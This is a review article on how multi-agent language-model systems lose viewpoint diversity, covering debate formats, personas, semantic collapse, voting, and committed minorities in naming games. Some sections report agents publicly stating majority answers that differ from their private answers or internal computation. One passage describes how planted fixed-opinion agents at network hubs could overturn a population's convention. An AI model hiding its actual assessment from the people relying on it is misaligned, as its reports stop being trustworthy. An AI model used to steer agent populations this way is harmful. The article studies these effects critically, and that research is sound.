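| Researchers without distinct roles | 5.57 | 7.95 | 6.75 | 7.03 |
| Experts from different fields | 4.65 | 8.50 | 8.02 | 6.42 |

The interdisciplinary experts' proposals were rated highest for both quality and novelty, but they scored only 0.6 points above those of junior peers on quality and were far more alike. A judge that reads one proposal at a time can rate each as novel without noticing how similar they are. On neuroscience, expert groups repeatedly combined multi-scale modelling, synaptic plasticity and clinical uses, while junior groups proposed work on attention, memory replay, timing and alternatives to the usual training method for neural networks.

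The scores of 8.08 and 4.65 were calculated across proposals from all 20 topics, so part of the variety comes from differences between topics. Within a single topic, junior peers still scored higher on average than interdisciplinary experts, but the gap was much smaller (2.76 versus 2.20).

Chen and colleagues attribute the narrowing to authority, because agents in groups with a leader tended to build on the leader's first message. Members opened with phrases of deference in 61 per cent of these discussions and with pushback in fewer than 1 per cent. Yet groups with a leader had the second-highest Vendi score in the main comparison, while interdisciplinary groups, which had no designated leader, had the lowest. The experts in those interdisciplinary groups were told to combine their fields, and this instruction alone may have produced many similar proposals about linking one level or discipline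 to another.

Seniority alone does not explain the gap either. When Chen and colleagues gave all agents equal standing and changed only their descriptions, agents described as senior researchers scored slightly higher for variety within a topic than those described as junior (an average of 3.02 versus 2.89). A developer who simply relabels the agents as first-year students should not expect more variety.

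### More agents and more communication

Chen and colleagues also varied group size from three to seven agents. As the groups grew, the average Vendi score within a topic, divided by the number of agents in the group, fell from 1.03 to 0.47. They interpret this as evidence that additional agents increasingly overlap with the existing ones.

The ratio makes larger groups look worse than they are because it divides the score by the number of agents, even though every group wrote one proposal regardless of its size. Each score came from 50 such proposals. If group size had made no difference, the score would have stayed at 3.09, but the ratio would still have fallen to 0.44 when the number of agents rose from three to seven. The score rose by 7 per cent to 3.32, with increases in 17 of the 20 topics, so the larger groups produced slightly more varied proposals.

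The conclusion that dense communication speeds up convergence is also more clear-cut than the evidence for it. Discussions began with the most variety in a format where agents wrote their first contribution without seeing anyone else's, a method called nominal group technique when used in meetings of people. Another format split the agents into new random subgroups each round, and its later rounds contained the most critical exchanges.

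But an early advantage did not always last until the final proposals. In a controlled comparison using agents described as senior researchers, Chen and colleagues compared the blind-writing format with one in which every agent saw the full conversation from the start. Full visibility produced more varied proposals on all 20 topics, with an average score of 3.13, compared with 2.67 for blind writing. With junior agents, the difference almost disappeared. GPT-5.1 also produced more varied proposals with full visibility than with blind writing, though both formats produced much more variety than its standard discussion format.

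Chen and colleagues' own comparison of models gives reason to doubt their conclusion that the structure of the interaction matters more than the model. In the same format and with the same roles, GPT-5.1 scored 1.66 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 3.09, a larger gap than that between junior peers and interdisciplinary experts within a topic. They also report a score of 2.20 for DeepSeek-V3 groups that they describe in the same way as those that scored 3.09, so small differences between formats deserve caution.

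### Personas and separate conversations

Chen's groups differed in several ways at once, including their roles, instructions and speaking order. In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) separated the effect of the personas from that of the conversation. Seven models answered 100 open-ended questions that people had asked chatbots about subjects such as religion, gender politics and economic systems. The personas ranged from none, to a single sentence naming an occupation, to a biography of about 150 words. Yao extracted the individual opinions from each answer and measured how much they differed in meaning.

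The single sentence giving an occupation accounted for most of the increase in the variety of opinions. It increased variety on all seven models, and its effect was about two and a half times that of the best simple alternative. The alternatives included a higher temperature and an instruction to consider diverse perspectives. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location did not consistently help, and on three models it made opinions less varied than the occupation alone did. Yao suggests that demographic details may push a model towards stereotypes. Adding more personas helped more than making them longer. When Yao divided 20 personas into four groups of five, between 59 and 82 per cent of the categories of opinion in each group appeared in none of the others.

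Discussion removed much of this benefit. Full biographies raised the number of opinion categories by 82 per cent, compared with no persona, when each persona answered a question and two neutral follow-ups in a separate conversation. The gain was 46 per cent when each persona gave a single answer, and 15 per cent when five personas discussed the question together for three rounds. Part of the difference may come from the number of personas, which was five in the discussions and 20 in the other formats. But when Yao compared the same five personas in separate conversations and in discussions, the separate conversations still covered more categories on all seven models.

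Telling agents to seek disagreement or to cover more ground did not spread their opinions further than a neutral prompt did, while telling them to seek agreement drew their opinions closer together. Like Qian's hostile instructions, instructions to disagree may change how agents talk to one another without widening the range of what they propose.

Still, about half of the opinion categories found in discussions did not appear in separate conversations, and vice versa, after allowing for differences expected from random sampling. A researcher who wants broad coverage can therefore use both formats and combine the results. Some of the extra opinions may be ones that nobody holds, and Yao's measures cannot detect this.

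### Mixed models and a thousand rounds

A group that combines different models has members with different training. Chen and colleagues combined DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Among junior peers, the mixed groups had an average Vendi score within a topic of 3.40, compared with 2.76 for DeepSeek-V3 alone, and they scored higher in 19 of 20 topics. In a smaller test with five topics, there was a gain of 34 per cent for senior experts but none for junior peers. The larger test is better evidence that mixing can help, but the gain could have come simply from adding GPT-4o and Claude to the pool rather than from the exchange between models.

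The benefit is harder to find in longer conversations. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, let three agents talk for 1,000 rounds with no topic, task or goal. The agents responded only to what they had already written, with no outside input. The models included GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. The agents kept using new words throughout, but the meaning of their messages soon stopped moving further from its starting point. Kong and colleagues call this semantic collapse. In a separate comparison, people's discussions on Reddit covered a clearly wider range of meanings than the models' conversations on the same topics.

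No retraining took place, so this narrowing differs from model collapse. Kong and colleagues propose that it comes from how language models generate text. Each message becomes part of the next prompt, and phrases that are already frequent there become more likely to occur again. In one small model, they found that internal components that copy earlier sequences became more active as the conversation went on. Words that were rare at the beginning mostly disappeared, while common ones survived.

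Kong and colleagues then tried 13 kinds of intervention. These included giving agents personas based on the biographies of well-known scholars, mixing three models, changing the number of agents, removing their memory and inserting random material every 30 rounds. None reliably broadened the conversations. Raising the temperature to its highest setting increased one model's vocabulary 36-fold, but its messages became more alike in meaning. Training a model to be diverse increased the distance between separate conversations, but only because each one degenerated into its own repetitive nonsense. Directly altering the model's internal activity to make it less compliant with others did not help either, and a single model talking to itself levelled off in the same way. Both results are evidence against conformity being the sole cause.

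The failure of 13 interventions is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most conditions had only three conversations per model and a moderate improvement could easily have missed statistical significance. The main measure also tracks how far a conversation moves from its starting point, so a group could debate the same five positions for 1,000 rounds and show no movement, despite losing none of them. A separate test with the Vendi score did find a narrowing over time, but only of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

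Different models also did not converge with one another. A classifier could still identify which model had written a text, with an average confidence of 97 per cent for GPT-5.6 and 99 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. Some models drifted towards individualist language and others towards collectivist language. Separate groups built on different models may therefore preserve differences that no single group would keep alone, provided that the groups do not read one another's text throughout the thousand rounds.

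## Agents that disagree in private and conform in public

An agent can give the majority's answer in a group discussion but a different one when a researcher asks it in private. The messages in the discussion don't show this dissent. Withholding it does the most harm when the private answer is right, because the other agents never see a response that might have changed their answers.

When an agent withholds a view in public, researchers can recover it by asking the agent privately, but the view is lost if the agent comes to adopt its public answer. Much of the research on withholding uses questions with a right answer, so that researchers can check whether the minority was correct.

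### When a correct minority grows

In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues model a team that chooses between a right and a wrong answer. Each agent has a private belief and makes a public statement in every round, after reading the latest statements of several others. If most of these match its belief, it states that belief. If most contradict it, the agent withholds its belief with probability $c$, the withholding rate, and states the majority's answer instead. It then adopts that answer as its own belief with probability $a$, the internalisation rate.

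An agent that states its belief may still change its mind. It reconsiders with a probability of $\rho$ times the share of statements that contradict it, and reconsidering leads to the right answer with probability $r$. The net correction rate is the rate at which this moves agents from wrong to right, minus the rate at which it moves them from right to wrong:

$$\gamma=\rho r-\rho(1-r)=\rho(2r-1) .$$

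Suppose almost everyone is wrong, so that the few agents with the right belief always face a wrong majority. A share $c$ of these few withhold, and $1-a$ of those who withhold keep the right belief. The remaining $1-c$ speak up. Everything they read contradicts them, so a share $\rho(1-r)$ of them switch to the wrong answer, but their statements also win converts. If each agent reads $q$ statements, each statement has $q$ readers on average and makes up $1/q$ of what each of them reads. One right statement therefore converts $q\times(\rho/q)\times r=\rho r$ agents. Every agent that speaks up thus leaves $1-\rho(1-r)+\rho r$, or $1+\gamma$, agents with the right belief. Adding the silent and the outspoken gives the growth factor of the minority:

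$$\Lambda = c(1-a)+(1-c)(1+\gamma)=1-ca+(1-c)\gamma .$$

The minority grows if $\Lambda$ is above 1, which means that speaking up wins more agents than silence loses. This happens when the withholding rate is below a critical value:

$$c^*=\frac{\gamma}{\gamma+a} .$$

If $a$ is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.3, the critical rate is 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. The table also shows what happens if agents rarely adopt what they state.

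| Withholding rate | Growth factor with a = 0.5 | Growth factor with a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 0.2 | 1.14 | 1.22 |
| 0.375 | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

With an internalisation rate of 0.5, the correct minority grows by 14 per cent a round if its members withhold a fifth of the time, and shrinks by 10 per cent a round if they withhold half the time. These figures hold if converts appear immediately. In the full model, agents read a statement one round after another agent makes it, which slows both growth and decline but does not change the critical rate. If $\rho$ is 0.5 and $r$ is 0.8, for example, growth at a withholding rate of 0.2 is about 11 per cent a round.

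If agents never adopt what they state, the critical rate is 1, so a minority can recover as long as its members sometimes speak. If reconsidering is no better than tossing a coin, the minority cannot grow even when everyone is candid. The threshold also requires each agent to read at least three others. An agent that reads only one statement treats it as the majority, so a single right statement is enough to make it conform to the right answer.

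The model covers questions with a right answer, because $r$ is the probability of reaching that answer. On a contested question, reconsidering might favour neither side. In that case $\gamma$ would be zero and the growth factor would be $1-ca$, so a small minority would shrink if its members sometimes withheld their view and sometimes adopted the majority's. This follows from the formula, but Mansuri and colleagues did not test it.

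### Five agents on a hiring panel

To test the model, Mansuri and colleagues used a hidden profile task, a design from social psychology in which a group can find the right answer only by pooling what its members know. Five agents choose between two job candidates, and the stronger candidate is the one with more positive findings from reference checks. All five read a briefing with three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. A typical agent also has private notes with one finding for the weaker candidate and two for the stronger, so it counts four to three and picks the wrong person. If five such agents pooled all their notes, the stronger candidate would win by 11 to 8. In three-quarters of the tasks, one to three agents have extra notes and can find the right answer alone.

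The agents first answered independently and then held three rounds of discussion. In each round, an agent published a recommendation and could reveal one of its notes. Nine language models each worked through 120 tasks under three conditions. One condition told agents to state their honest answer even if it contradicted everyone else, one gave no extra instruction, and one told them that the team valued agreement and would evaluate them on cohesion as well as correctness.

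Withholding was more common under the cohesive instruction than under the honest one. The gain from discussion (the final majority's accuracy minus the first majority's) shrank as the estimated withholding rate rose relative to the team's own critical rate. The same pattern appeared on two of three other benchmarks, which covered general group decisions and medical diagnoses. The relation was unclear on the third, which required agents to combine facts from several documents.

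Models that reason step by step before answering withheld less than the others. They still stayed above their critical rate under every instruction, because they adopted the majority's answer more often. When Mansuri and colleagues switched reasoning off in five models and reduced it to the minimum in a sixth, the gain from discussion rose in all six. Agents generally internalised less and corrected more, while withholding did not change consistently.

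Reasoning models also tended to reveal notes that supported their own choice. GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, more often shared enough evidence to settle the question. It used that evidence less well but still gained more from discussion.

Mansuri and colleagues also tested four models while controlling whether agents withheld their private answers. When the software replaced every public answer with the visible majority's, the gain almost disappeared. When it published each agent's private answer, the gain rose only for GPT-4o-mini. The other three models' private and public answers already matched, so they had no hidden dissent to reveal. This is the best evidence that withholding private answers can cause a group to fail, and that it was not what limited most of these models.

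### What a private answer measures

The researchers asked for the private answers in a separate query. In it they repeated the task, the agent's notes, the shared evidence and the latest recommendations, and told the agent that nobody on the panel would see the reply. They used a separate query because a model that has just committed to a public answer tends to make its private answer match.

A private answer is still a model's response to a prompt, so a different prompt might produce a different answer. Mansuri and colleagues do not claim that the private answer shows what the model believes. They found that asking for the private and public answers in one reply changed the estimated internalisation rate, while the withholding rate was more stable.

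Their withholding rate also includes agents that changed their minds. It counts every round in which an agent publicly states the majority's answer after privately giving a different one in the previous round, even if its private answer has also changed. In the reasoning models, both the revealed notes and the new private answer supported the majority in most of these rounds. If the notes revealed so far favour the wrong candidate, an agent that counts the visible findings correctly will pick that candidate. Some apparent conformity may therefore be sound reasoning from incomplete evidence.

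*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) takes another approach and looks inside the model. Ni and Zou asked agents questions such as "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands?" Three scripted agents then insisted on Rome. Nobody mentioned Spain, so any trace of it in the model's internal activity had to come from the model's own work on the question. Ni and Zou measured how much more often the unstated place ranked among the 100 strongest words in that activity than an unrelated place did, with 0 meaning no difference. Among agents that gave in, the score was 0.85 for one small Qwen model, 0.22 and 0.24 for two other models, and 0.03 for Llama.

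The trace does not depend on an agent rereading its earlier answer. When Ni and Zou hid that answer, agents that conformed scored between 0.25 and 0.43 in all four models. Strengthening the trace of the right country restored the original answer in up to 41 per cent of attempts in one Qwen model and 19 per cent in another, though the second result was hard to distinguish from the control. It had no effect in the other two models. Ni and Zou conclude that an agent can compute the premise of the right answer while stating the wrong one, which is not the same as believing it.

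Agents sometimes give up dissenting views in private too. In *Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026), a few agents kept repeating a false claim, and the others adopted it in their private answers more often than they endorsed it in public. Most of these false answers remained when the researchers reworded the question to ask for the agent's own view. A transcript can therefore understate how much a group has been influenced, as well as exaggerate how much its members agree.

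### Film ratings and the spiral of silence

In 1974 the political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed that people who think their opinion is unpopular keep quiet for fear of isolation. Their silence makes the opinion look rarer, so more people keep quiet. She called this the spiral of silence. In *Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents*, Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2025) looked for the same pattern in language model agents, which do not fear isolation.

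In one experiment, 100 agents rated a new film one after another on a scale from 1 to 10. Some agents saw only the average of all earlier ratings, some received only a persona with an occupation and interests, some had both and some had neither. Every new rating changed the average that the next agent saw, which created a feedback loop.

| | With personas | Without personas |
|---|---|---|
| Agents see the running average | An early lead grows and ratings converge | Ratings stay close to the early average |
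| Agents do not see it | Ratings stay varied, with no trend | Ratings are nearly identical and mostly positive |

The spiral appeared only when agents had personas and also saw a running average. The personas made the agents disagree, and seeing the average gradually reduced that disagreement. In one example with GPT-4o-mini, agents with only personas kept giving a film both positive and negative ratings throughout. When they also saw the average, the side with a slight early lead came to dominate.

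The ratings alone cannot show that any agent withheld an opinion. Zhong and colleagues did not ask for private ratings, and every agent gave a number, so none was literally silent. The prompt listed the average alongside the film's title and plot, as a review site would, so an agent that moved towards the average may have been using it as information about a film it had not seen. The persona-only runs show that the average reduced variety, but only a private rating could show whether agents still held their earlier opinion. The models were also small, and a single average is a much simpler social signal than a conversation.

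### When the silent side is the majority

Silence can also make a majority look like a minority. In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately reject a norm but follow it because each thinks the others accept it. For example, Prentice and Miller found in 1993 that students overestimated how comfortable their peers were with drinking on campus.

*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) tested whether agents reproduce this pattern in 100 scenarios on topics such as work, climate policy and education. In one scenario, a neighbourhood association wants to phase out petrol leaf blowers. The prompts gave 16 of 20 agents a private objection and the other four a private reason for support. The objectors were also told that others seemed to support the plan and instructed to try to fit in. Eight randomly chosen agents spoke in each of two rounds.

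Across eight models, between 64 and 94 per cent of the objectors who spoke did not oppose the norm in public. When YS removed both the remark about other people's support and the goal of fitting in, the range was still 52 to 92 per cent. YS concludes that conformity emerges from the interaction, not the instructions. But models responded very differently to the change, with conformity falling from 92 to 52 per cent in Llama 3.3 and rising from 79 to 89 per cent in DeepSeek V4 Pro.

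Some of the apparent conformity may come from the scoring. YS counted words such as "harmful" as opposition and words such as "reasonable" as support, and treated neutral statements as conforming. The private objection to the leaf-blower plan includes a concession that the goal is understandable, so an agent that repeated this mixed view in public could score as neutral and be counted as a conformist. In a check on GPT-4o-mini, human readers agreed with the scoring in 82 per cent of scenarios and found more conformity than it did, which is somewhat reassuring for that model. But YS did not test what the same agents would say in public without having read anyone else's views, so it is hard to separate social pressure from the models' usual politeness.

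YS then added an agent that openly voiced serious concerns and asked whether it was the only one. Open opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points in 48 per cent of scenarios for GPT-4o, but in at most 26 per cent for the other seven models. Telling the agents that several people had privately expressed the same concerns raised this share to 64 per cent for GPT-4o and from 9 to 47 per cent for Llama. Announcing a poll in which 80 per cent opposed the norm had less effect, with shares of 25 and 36 per cent respectively. For Kimi-K2.7, none of the three messages raised open opposition by more than 30 points in any scenario.

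After the discussion in YS, agents from three of the models estimated what percentage of members privately objected. The average estimates for the three models were 66, 49 and 42 per cent, but the true figure was 80 per cent. A researcher who used such agents to simulate public opinion, and read only their messages, could also underestimate private objection.

These norms have no right answer, so the critical rate does not apply to them. The prompts also supplied the private objections, so the experiment measures whether agents express an assigned view. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh, Mohaddes and colleagues (2026) also studied questions without a right answer. They gave agents roles such as senior academics and a junior researcher, and one of the agents could be worse off for disagreeing openly. Huang and colleagues list this paper among the studies in which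 agents agreed in the discussion but kept or returned to their own view in private.

### Instructions to dissent

Telling agents to be honest is the easiest remedy. On the hiring panel, it reduced withholding and increased the gain from discussion. It did not bring the reasoning models below their critical rate, because these models were giving up the right answer and adopting the majority's, which being honest does not prevent.

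The evidence agents have also affects how readily they speak up. Mansuri and colleagues found that the choice of benchmark changed withholding about as much as the instructions did. Agents withheld least when each private clue ruled out one option, and most when nearly all the clues were neutral. Developers could therefore give agents access to evidence that clearly contradicts a wrong answer, as well as permission to disagree.

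A lone agent that speaks up may still fail to persuade anyone. In a controlled test, Hao and colleagues chose the answers an agent saw from its four peers. With no correct peer, the agent answered correctly 5.6 per cent of the time. One correct peer raised this to 14 per cent, two to 61 per cent and three to 89 per cent.

Instructions to think independently can make agents resist good arguments as well as bad ones. Hao and colleagues gave such an instruction to the 20% of agents most likely to follow their peers. Switches from right to wrong answers fell by 1.4 percentage points and switches from wrong to right by 2.1, with no detectable change in accuracy. The same instruction raised accuracy by almost 15 points in a group that the researchers had selected using the answer key, which a real system would not have.

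The withholding model helps to explain this result. An instruction to resist other agents may lower internalisation, which helps a correct minority, but it may also make the majority less willing to reconsider. If it halves both $a$ and $\gamma$ in the earlier example, from 0.5 to 0.25 and from 0.3 to 0.15, the critical rate stays at 0.375. A useful instruction would have to make agents more willing to state their views without making them less open to the views of others.

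### Independent answers and votes

Collecting agents' answers before discussion preserves a record of early disagreement. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, had every agent draft a solution before reading anyone else's, which improved results by up to 3.3 per cent. A second method, which also limited communication during the discussion, improved them by up to 7.4 per cent. These are the largest gains, not typical ones, and the experiments used only Llama 3 models. Independent drafts are not enough, since the agents on the hiring panel also answered alone first and many teams still failed.

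Whether agents conform may also depend on whether they can see their own first answer. In Ni and Zou's experiment, the small Qwen model gave in to its peers on 8 per cent of questions when its earlier answer was visible and on 89 per cent when it was hidden. Llama gave in more often when its answer was visible (90 per cent) than when it was hidden (71 per cent). A developer would therefore have to test each model. An agent that keeps its first answer will also keep it when it is wrong.

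The most radical remedy is to skip the discussion and count the independent answers. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared the two methods with groups of five agents on seven benchmarks. These are the average accuracies:

| Model | Single agent | Best form of debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

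For Qwen, voting's lead over debate comes almost entirely from an arithmetic test, on which voting scored 99 per cent and the form of debate that did best overall scored 76. On the other six benchmarks, the two were level at about 73 per cent. Hao and colleagues also found no advantage for discussion in a larger test. Agents that read each other's reasoning used 57 per cent more text but reached the same accuracy, 77.35 per cent, as agents that reconsidered alone and then voted.

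Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical reason. They treat an agent's belief as a tally to which it adds every answer it reads. Suppose six of an agent's ten points are on the right answer, and a peer with the same tally gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time. After reading the peer's answer, the agent's expected share for the right answer is (6 + 0.6)/11, which is still 60 per cent. Discussion can move a particular group either way, but it does not improve beliefs on average. This result depends on the assumption that a right answer is no more persuasive than a wrong one. In the withholding model, a correct minority can recover only if that assumption is false.

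In a majority vote, two right answers out of five always lose to three identical wrong ones. Voting also cannot combine scattered evidence. On the hiring panel, a vote before discussion picks the wrong candidate unless at least three of the five agents have the extra notes. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) addresses when to overturn a majority vote. It starts from the premise that debate can expose errors but also suppress correct minority opinions, and that existing methods cannot tell these cases apart.

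The voting method also matters. When Kaesberg and colleagues let agents approve as many answers as they liked, the agents often approved all of them, and 59 per cent of discussions ended without a decision. If each agent has to choose one answer, the system can publish the full count instead of only the winner. Users can then see that the agents split three to two, for example, a disagreement that a unanimous statement at the end of a discussion may hide. On contested questions, which no test can settle, the count may be more useful than the winning answer.

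## Persistent minorities in large populations of agents

An agent that hides its view or adopts the majority's answer makes its own minority smaller. Some agents do neither, because a researcher or an owner has fixed their position. These agents form a committed minority, and enough of them can win over everyone else. Most measurements of how many are needed come from a game about arbitrary words, which is much simpler than a public debate but allows an exact count.

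### A game that rewards agreement

In each round of the naming game, software draws two agents at random from a population, and each picks a word from a list without seeing the other's choice. Both gain points if the words match and lose points if they differ. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) mostly used 24 copies of one language model. Agents gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Each agent saw a record of its last five encounters, but the prompt described a game with a single partner and never mentioned a population.

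The populations still settled on a common word with all four models, with up to 200 agents, and with as many as 26 letters to choose from.

The winning option was often predictable, even when single agents had no preference. When an agent with an empty memory had to choose between the letters Q and M, it picked each about half the time. But all 40 populations of Llama 3 and all 40 of Llama 3.1 settled on M, as did 36 of 40 populations of Llama 2. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 26 of 40 populations settled on M, which could be chance, since 40 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about 8 per cent of the time.

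The bias comes from how a model responds to its memory. When a Llama 3.1 agent had played M against Q and then Q against M, it picked M next 85 per cent of the time. With the letters swapped, an unbiased agent would pick Q 85 per cent of the time, but Llama 3.1 picked Q only 45 per cent of the time. Each extra M enters another agent's memory. A developer who tests one agent alone would therefore miss the tendency that determines which option the group drops.

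### How many agents it takes

Flint Ashery and colleagues then started with populations in which every agent remembered only one letter, and added agents that always played the other letter. The table gives the smallest number of these added agents that overturned the convention.

| Model | Population | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
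| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

For comparison, they cite an experiment with people that found a critical share of 25 per cent, and theoretical models that put it between 10 and 40 per cent. The lowest figures should be read with care because the single agent that overturned Q was pushing Llama 3 towards the letter its populations chose anyway, and Llama 3.1 abandoned Q with no committed agents. The highest figure, 16 agents out of 24, is a majority.

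A simplified rule shows why a few more committed agents can make such a difference. Suppose a large population uses word A, a share $c$ of its agents always plays B, and everyone else plays whichever word their partners used most in the last five encounters. If B makes up a share $x$ of all plays, its share settles where

$$x = c+(1-c)\,(10x^3-15x^4+6x^5) .$$

The second bracket is the chance that at least three of five partners played B.

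| Committed to B | Final share of plays using B | Effective number of words |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 1.41 |
| 16% | 23% | 1.71 |
| 17% | 100% | 1.00 |

When 10 per cent of agents are committed to B, a few others happen to meet B three times in five and switch, but they soon switch back. Above about 16.5 per cent, agents switch to B faster than they switch back, and A disappears. B survives in every row because its committed users never drop it, while A has no committed users and survives only if B's committed group stays small. Diversity increases with each extra committed agent up to the threshold and disappears just above it.

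### Whether the models remembered the game

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the agents developed these conventions spontaneously. They point to a rule in the simulation code that cuts an agent's list of words down to the one that last produced a match, which makes later matches on that word more likely. They also suspect that the models' training data included descriptions of such games. When they showed 14 models the instructions and asked what the set-up resembled, most recognised a coordination game and correctly identified the best move after a match, which is to repeat the matching word, but fewer predicted that everyone would converge.

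*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), the original team's response, reports that all the models questioned took the game to be between two players. If agents rigidly repeated their first successful word, different pairs would get stuck on different words, and the population would never agree. Recall of training data also doesn't easily explain why different models favour different words, or why Llama 3.1 spontaneously leaves a settled convention.

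Their argument from committed minorities is weaker. They say an agent following a memorised strategy would stick to the established word, but an agent that knows coordination games might equally switch when its partners start using a different one. The complaint about the code matters less now, because the same group later described a version in which agents have only a memory of five encounters and no list to cut down. Most populations still converged.

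If agents copy one another because their training data covered coordination games, the losing word still disappears. The dispute over the origin of this behaviour therefore matters less to the study of viewpoint loss than to research that uses populations of agents to learn about people.

### Larger groups and better-connected agents

That later version appears in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025). With two words and five remembered encounters, an agent has only 1,365 possible memories. The researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose either word given each memory, then used these records to simulate the agents without querying the model again. This let them run populations of up to a million, as Quadir reports in a statement from City St George's, University of London. They used 11 word pairs with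 social meaning, such as "her" and "his".

Interaction sometimes strengthened a preference that single agents already had, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created one where there was none. Single Llama agents leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". Populations of Qwen and Phi settled on "her" while those of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly the same initial preferences.

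In a small population playing the naming game, early chance events can lead either word to win. Chance matters less as the population grows, and beyond a certain size the same word wins every time. That size was 2 for one pair of words with Llama and about 10,000 for another with Qwen. The weaker word can often win only by chance, so many small, separate groups could keep both words in use somewhere, while one large population would keep only one. Chance has the opposite effect when developers retrain models on generated text, because it can eliminate a rare view, and a larger sample makes that less likely.

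However, large Llama populations never agreed on one word when choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more". Both words in each pair stayed in use, even without any committed agents.

Real agents rarely interact with every other agent. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed 10,000 of these simulated agents on networks and looked for the smallest share of committed agents that overturned a convention in half of the runs. On a network with a few highly connected hubs, the median share was 3 per cent when the committed agents occupied the hubs, 16 per cent when they were scattered at random and 35 per cent when they had the fewest connections.

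These three groups each account for roughly the same share of play. In the standard version of the game, the software picks a connection at random and the agents at both ends play, so an agent with twelve times as many connections plays twelve times as often. The published connection counts imply that the best-connected 2.5 per cent of agents fill about 16 per cent of the places in all encounters, as do the least-connected 35 per cent. On this network, a committed group seems to need to fill about a sixth of the places, however many agents that takes.

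For some models, the critical share depended even more on whether the committed agents promoted or opposed the word the model favoured. When any agent could meet any other, a median of 24 per cent of the population had to be committed to overturn Llama's favoured word, but only 0.2 per cent to establish it. For GPT-4o the figures were 17 and 10 per cent. In seven cases on the networks, the convention changed only when every agent was committed to the alternative.

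When each agent had only four fixed neighbours, GPT-4o and Phi populations were easier to overturn, while Llama's favoured word became harder to dislodge. These networks also ended one of the two lasting disagreements, because Llama populations in them always agreed on either "old" or "young".

Passaro and colleagues treat the critical share as a measure of vulnerability to attack. An attacker would only need to place agents with fixed opinions where many others will meet them, without tampering with any existing agent.

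### Ten agents that never move

In the naming game, agents lose points when they disagree, and they exchange words without giving reasons. *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun, 2026) removed the points and had agents justify their opinions. Fifty Llama 3.2 agents discussed a policy question for ten rounds, reading everyone's opinions and justifications each round. Opinions ran from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). Up to ten agents stayed at +2 throughout. The others began at −1, 0 or +1 and could move one step per round. The table gives their average shift.

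| Topic | No fixed agents | 4 fixed agents | 10 fixed agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety regulation | 0.02 | 0.68 | 1.49 |
| Vaccine mandates | 0.66 | 1.55 | 1.89 |
| Stricter immigration policy | 0.78 | 1.51 | 1.91 |
| Action on climate change | 0.77 | 1.05 | 1.92 |

With ten fixed agents, the others ended an average of only 0.08 from the extreme on climate change. The fixed agents made up one-fifth of the group and their view was certain to survive, but the three moderate positions that the other agents started with almost vanished. This result would count as a success if the only criterion were whether the minority's view survived.

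On three topics, more than a third of the largest shift also occurred without fixed agents, so the model seems to lean in that direction by itself. On climate change, the shift was smaller with two fixed agents (0.61) than with none. Berjawi and colleagues never fixed agents at −2. This seems to matter, because in the naming game a committed group needs far more members when it pushes against a model's tendency.

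They also argue that language amplifies a minority's influence, because ten fixed agents shifted opinions by only 0.47 in a standard mathematical model of opinion change, much less than among language models. But they had set that model's agents to give half the weight to their starting opinions. If the agents had instead averaged the current opinions around them, their opinions would have shifted by about 1.8 in ten rounds, nearly as much as the language models' did.

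The fixed agents may have influenced wording too. When there were more of them, the other agents' justifications resembled theirs more closely in the last round, even where opinions had moved only moderately. Berjawi and colleagues warn that someone who reads only the text could overestimate how much the group agrees. The evidence for this is limited because the fixed agents rewrote their own justifications every round, so they may also have moved toward the others' wording. A similarity score also can't show whether wording converged faster than opinions measured on a five-point scale.

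Developers could use committed agents to keep a minority viewpoint in a discussion, but no single share of them is safe for every model, because the same share can be too small to affect a population of agents running one model and large enough to take over a population running another. Assigning committed agents to every position would prevent any position from disappearing, but the developers would then have decided in advance which positions the discussion contains, and the committed agents could no longer learn anything from it.

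### An agent-only social network

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents only, opened on 28 January 2026. People set up the agents, which then post, comment and vote. Researchers can observe a large population there outside the laboratory, but the available studies measure variety in post content and do not count the positions agents take.

The first results gave little sign of homogenisation. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that the average content of a day's posts soon stopped changing, but individual posts remained very different from one another. Agents hardly responded to feedback or to the agents they talked with. By contrast, *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites work in which agents shifted towards the kinds of posts that attracted upvotes.

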